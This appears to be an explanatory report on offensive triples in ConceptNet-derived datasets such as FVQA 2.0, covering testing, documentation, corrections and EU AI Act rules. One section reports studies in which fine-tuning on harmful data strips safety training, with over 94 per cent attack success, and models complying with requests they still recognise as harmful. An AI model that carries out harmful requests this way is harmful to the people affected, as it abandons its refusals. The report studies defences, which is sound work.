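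These tests measure only positive and negative feeling. A good score on them does not guarantee that a system is free of slurs, since the maintainers reported the hateful synonyms about three years after they began adjusting the vectors. In an article for Luminoso, Speer called the term "de-biasing" "somewhat overpromising", because no algorithm can make flawed human data objectively fair, and prejudice can enter at another stage. ConceptNet's notes for the August 2019 vectors likewise tell users to test the output of their own system.

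### Toxic training data in current models

Developers now usually start from a language model that has had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid abuse. They may then fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own dataset. Recent studies disagree more about how easily developers can prevent bad data from undoing the safety training than about whether bad data can undo it.

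*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples. With 10 per cent harmful data, or 500 examples, attacks on one test succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar findings, and adds that a model may still recognise a request as harmful after such training, even though it no longer refuses it.

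The share of harmful data in that experiment is close to the earlier estimate for FVQA 2.0, in which 200 to 270 of the 2,262 training examples would be inappropriate if nobody had removed them. But harmful fine-tuning examples typically teach a model to carry out dangerous requests, while a crude question with a one-word answer teaches it a bad association. The 94 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict the effect of a few obscene triples, though it is still a reason to review fine-tuning data carefully.

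Developers can also protect a model during fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites earlier work that maintained safe behaviour by adding safety examples equal to at most 5 per cent of the data. Larger amounts can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limited how far fine-tuning could increase harmful responses, and kept the original model's safety essentially intact even when half the data was harmful. Both defences concern harmful responses in general, and a politely worded stereotype might not count as one.

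*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for leaving some toxic text in training data. It proposes that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixed in with unrelated ideas, so attempts to suppress toxicity damage other abilities or miss their target. A model trained on more examples should represent toxicity more distinctly, which would let developers suppress it more precisely.

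To test this, they trained small models from scratch on filtered web pages, adding between 0 and 25 per cent of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections, including preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The toxicity scores below range from 0 to 100 and come from prompts about demographic groups.

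| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every correction method. The benefit from ordinary fine-tuning was small, and toxicity under steering rose again when the share of 4chan text went above 10 per cent. Li and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, the tool that Speer had criticised, so some of the scores may reflect its biases. Their models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

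This result gives a dataset builder little reason to keep bad triples. In the experiment, 10 per cent was around two billion tokens, whereas a generated dataset might add a few hundred short examples. The 4chan text also came before the correction, but a graph-based dataset often comes last, when no further correction may follow. Such a dataset also presents the bad answer as the right one.

### Testing the finished system

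A builder can find out what a system repeats by comparing three versions of it: one trained without the generated dataset, one trained on the unreviewed dataset and one on the reviewed dataset. All three should get the same prompts, and raters shouldn't know which version produced each answer. This comparison supplies the control missing from the COMET and story tests.

Suppose the builder writes 200 questions based on triples that reviewers removed, and gets these invented results:

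| Version | Offensive answers to 200 questions |
|---|---|
| Without the dataset | 6 |
| Unreviewed dataset | 46 |
| Reviewed dataset | 10 |

The unreviewed data added about 40 offensive answers, and the review prevented 36 of them. The four that remained could come from bad examples that the reviewers missed or from chance, and the builder would need to test more prompts to tell which. Another six offensive answers appear even without the dataset. These probably come from pretraining, so further cleaning of the triples won't remove them, but an output filter might.

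To estimate how often ordinary users would see a bad answer, the builder needs a separate random sample of realistic questions, because questions written to provoke bad answers can't measure that. The rule of three applies here too, so a sample of 3,000 answers with no bad ones would put the rate for realistic questions below about 0.1 per cent. The system's output filter should be on for this test, as it will be for users, and off for the comparison of the three versions.

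## Releasing the dataset and correcting it later

Anyone who downloads a generated dataset needs to know how much inappropriate content it may still contain and which parts nobody has checked. Only the dataset's builder can tell them, and a builder who kept good review records already has nearly all of this information.

### What existing documentation discloses

The table compares the information in two public documents with what a stranger would need to judge the risk. The documents are the FVQA 2.0 paper by Lin and colleagues and the dataset card, or description page, for the copy of ConceptNet on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

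| What a user needs | FVQA 2.0 paper | ConceptNet card |
|---|---|---|
| Graph version | Not given | Not given |
| Sources of the triples | ConceptNet and the original FVQA | Main sources, plus a label for each triple |
| Review criteria | "Sexual, offensive, and other inappropriate" | None |
| Reviewers and their agreement | Two annotators, agreement not given | None |
| Items removed, by kind | About 200 triples, not divided by kind | None |
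| Estimated residual rate | "A small number" | None |
| Parts nobody reviewed | Not given | None |

The comparison is a little unfair because the card describes a graph that other people built, but the card's gaps still matter to builders who get their triples from that dataset. Its warning about inappropriate content applies only to two files of raw volunteer sentences, about 2.9 million lines in total, so a reader could easily conclude that someone had cleaned the 34 million triples in the main file. The card also describes the weights as running from 0 to 1, with higher meaning more certain, although some weights in release 5.6 were above 15. A builder who believed the card might use the weights to filter triples for quality.

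Lin and colleagues' statement is better than the card because it at least gives a number. The most useful addition would be a sentence on whether anyone read the training examples. Stating the graph version would also help, because without it users can't tell whether the triples predate the stronger filtering of 2020.

### A model statement

A short statement can cover everything in the table. All the numbers in this one are invented:

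> The 4,999 test questions use English triples in ConceptNet 5.8 that come only from Open Mind Common Sense and WordNet. Two fluent English speakers independently read all 2,400 selected triples, then every question with its photograph and accepted answers. They followed version 2 of the attached criteria, which assume adult users. Their agreement on the triples (kappa) was 0.61, and a third reader settled disputes. The readers removed 150 triples: 70 sexual, 30 with slurs or insults, 40 stereotypes and 10 others. They also rejected 60 questions because of their photographs. A new reader then checked a random 500 of the 5,000 remaining questions and found one inappropriate question, which this release omits. At that rate, about nine remain among the other 4,500, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 43. Nobody has read the 12,000 training questions. A program removed those that used any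 of the 150 rejected triples, and an automatic filter (settings attached) screened the rest.

The last few sentences will probably matter most to developers, because a system learns from the training questions. Giving the upper limit with the estimate also keeps readers from treating nine as an exact count.

A dataset whose builder reports 43 possibly bad questions can look worse than one whose builder reports nothing, even if the second contains many more. Journals and conferences could remove this disadvantage by asking every builder for the same figures.

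### Why fixes to the graph don't reach existing datasets

Once a program has written a triple into a question, the question stays the same even if the graph's maintainers later correct or delete the triple. The original FVQA appeared in 2016, so any triples that Lin and colleagues took from it are probably older than ConceptNet's clean-ups of 2017 and 2020.

New datasets can also miss the fixes, because common tools still supply an old release. As of June 2026, the ConceptNet loader in the stable version of PyKEEN downloaded a file whose address includes "5.7.0", the release before the 2020 filtering. The loaders in PyKEEN's older documentation and its development version have the same address. The loader also reads only the relation and the two terms of each triple, so its users lose the record of the source.

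The original loading code for the Hugging Face copy also downloaded release 5.7.0. The stored copy has 34,074,917 triples, exactly as many as that release, so it is almost certainly the same data. Another Hugging Face copy, from March 2026, has the same number of triples but keeps a column for the source. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, offers the Hugging Face version, so people who get the data there are two steps away from the maintainers.

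Keeping a loader on one release makes sense because PyKEEN's users compare methods for predicting missing links in a graph, and their results would stop being comparable if the data changed without notice. A loader could keep 5.7 and still display a message about the later filtering. The research archive Zenodo does something similar on its page for the 5.7 raw data from ConceptNet (2019), which has a notice that a newer version exists.

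But following that notice doesn't solve the problem. The newer record, from ConceptNet (2020), contains 47 gigabytes of input for the program that builds ConceptNet's graph. The 5.8 filtering happens during the build, so anyone who takes dictionary entries straight from the archive gets them unfiltered.

### Correcting a released dataset

Corrections are much easier if every question has a permanent ID and is stored with the ID of the triple it came from. When someone reports a question, the builder can find every other question from that triple, including any in the training set. Without the triple's ID, the builder would have to search for similar wording, which would miss questions where the offensive term is only in the answer.

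People also need somewhere to send reports. The *ConceptNet blog* (Speer, 2021) listed Speer's own address at Luminoso for reporting bad links, and she later left the company. A public issue page or a shared mailbox is more likely to keep working after someone changes jobs, which matters for datasets that doctoral students build. The report form should ask for the question's number so that people don't have to repeat the offensive text.

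When someone reports a bad triple, its contributor may have written others. The raw Open Mind Common Sense files on Hugging Face give a contributor number, a date and an activity for each sentence, so a builder who can match the triple to a sentence in those files can look up what else that contributor wrote.

When the maintainers publish a new release of the graph, the builder should rerun the filters and list any triples in the dataset that the new release no longer contains. Some will be missing because the maintainers judged them offensive, but others will be missing for unrelated reasons. The largest data change in ConceptNet 5.8 separated Indonesian from Malay, which had shared a language code, so a simple comparison with 5.7 would show many harmless Indonesian triples as deleted. Release 5.7 had also changed some terms by adding details of their meaning, such as a WordNet topic. People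 should read the list before removing anything from the dataset.

For a dataset as small as FVQA 2.0, the comparison saves little time, since one person could reread all 1,671 new triples in under five hours. It is more useful with hundreds of thousands of triples. ConceptNet may never have another release, so it also makes sense to rerun the filters whenever a better word list or model becomes available.

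Each correction should produce a new numbered release with a list of what changed. This list is invented:

| Release | Questions | Triple | Change | How the builder found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 412 | 1093 | Deleted, sexual | User's report |
| 1.1 | 413, 2206 | 1093 | Deleted, sexual | Search for the same triple |
| 1.1 | 3150 | 77 | New photograph | User's report |
| 1.2 | 1904 | 561 | Deleted, slur | Comparison with a newer graph |

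Researchers sometimes resist changing a test set because old and new scores won't match exactly. But the effect is small when few questions change. For example, deleting 10 of 2,820 questions can change a system's accuracy by at most about 0.35 percentage points. Researchers can avoid confusion by giving the release number beside each score. Old releases can remain available for checking past results, with a notice that points to the new one.

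The builder can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. ConceptNet's licence allows anyone to share its data and forbids anyone who adapts it from adding restrictions. A machine-readable removal list at least lets people clean their copies. It won't fix systems already trained on the deleted questions, so their developers will have to retrain them or block the bad answers.

### Whether to publish the removed items

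Publishing the removed triples would help others who build datasets from the same graph. They could delete those triples without paying reviewers to find them again, use them to test a filter, or plant them in a review to check whether reviewers catch them. Readers could also see how strict the original review was. ConceptNet's maintainers already publish a similar blocklist.

The argument against publishing is that it gathers the worst material into one convenient file. Someone could use it to train an abusive system. More likely, a program that collects web pages for training language models will copy the file without its explanation.

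A reasonable compromise is to publish an identifier and the kind of each removed triple, and to give the text to researchers who ask. ConceptNet's identifiers won't work for the public list because they contain the words of the triple. The builder can instead publish a hash of each triple, which is a code computed from its text. The same text always gives the same hash, so other builders can hash their own triples and delete any that match.

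A hash hides the text from casual readers and web crawlers, which is most of what the builder wants. A determined person could still recover the text by computing the hashes of all 34 million triples and looking for matches. Any change to the text, such as a plural or an added word sense, produces a different hash, so the list should state the graph version and how the builder wrote out each triple.

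Builders should treat rejected questions about photographs differently, keeping each question and its photograph private and deleting the pairing once the review is over. Publishing an obscene question beside a picture of a real woman harms her again each time, and the triple alone is enough for filtering.

### What users of the dataset should do

Lin and colleagues call for "extra care" in applications that interact directly with real users but don't specify what that care involves. A developer who only downloads the dataset can take several precautions before the public uses the system.

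A developer who uses the dataset in a product can screen it again under criteria written for the product's own users. A dataset builder who had adult researchers in mind may have kept questions that are unsuitable for a school. The developer can start with the training examples, because a system doesn't learn from test questions that the developer keeps out of training.

The developer should then test the trained system with prompts aimed at the triples most likely to be bad. A published removal list is the best starting point. Without one, the developer can search the graph for slurs, sexual words and triples about groups of people, and turn the results into questions. If the system answers questions about pictures, ordinary questions about photographs of people are also worth trying. Filling each of FVQA 2.0's 440 templates with harmless words and asking the resulting question about ten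 photographs would give 4,400 answers, which someone could read in about six hours at five seconds each.

If the tests reveal problems, limiting what the system can do may be more reliable than filtering every bad answer. An app for identifying household objects could refuse any question whose answer is a person. It would also refuse some harmless questions, such as which person in a picture can repair a pipe, but few of its users would miss them. A product that needs to talk about people will have to depend more on an output filter.

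Users will find problems that the tests missed, so they need an easy way to report an answer. The developer should keep the question, the answer and the system's version with each report, plus the photograph if the user agrees. If the fault comes from the dataset, the developer should tell whoever built it, or other systems will keep learning from the same example.

A warning label can't replace any of this. It can help a developer who reads it and has time to act on it, but it often isn't passed along with the data. PyKEEN's page for its ConceptNet loader gives the number of triples and a citation but no warning about content, so someone who gets the graph there may never learn of the problem. People who talk to the finished system are unlikely to see any dataset's documentation. A warning that "a small number" of bad items may remain could mean five or 100, so a developer can't use it to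 decide how much checking to do.

### Rules that apply in 2026

The data-quality rules in the European Union's AI Act probably won't apply directly to most common-sense datasets, because they are in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. A benchmark of questions about photographs isn't in that category, but a developer who used the questions to train an exam-scoring system would have to follow the rules for that system.

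According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk systems must manage how their data is sourced, labelled and cleaned. They must also look for and take measures against biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors. A stereotype about a nationality could clearly matter under these rules in a hiring system. A sexual joke about a banana is less clearly covered, though it would be hard to defend as relevant. The rules apply to test data as well as training data, so they include benchmarks used only for testing.

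Developers don't have to comply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Technical standards to support the rules are also late. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the standards bodies are still working on the rest.

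The duties fall mainly on whoever provides the high-risk system. Suppliers normally have to give that provider the information it needs, but Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, explains that those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A freely licensed dataset probably counts as such a component. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, encourages these developers to describe their datasets in "data sheets" but does not require it.

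Under a separate rule, companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The template covers public datasets, synthetic data and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, how the company removed illegal content. Most crude jokes and stereotypes are legal, so a company could complete the summary without mentioning them.

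*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers open templates for documenting data, models and applications under the Act. The templates are designed for systems that need to show compliance, so a small research dataset may not need all of them. Its builder could use the data template and add the review figures from the model statement.
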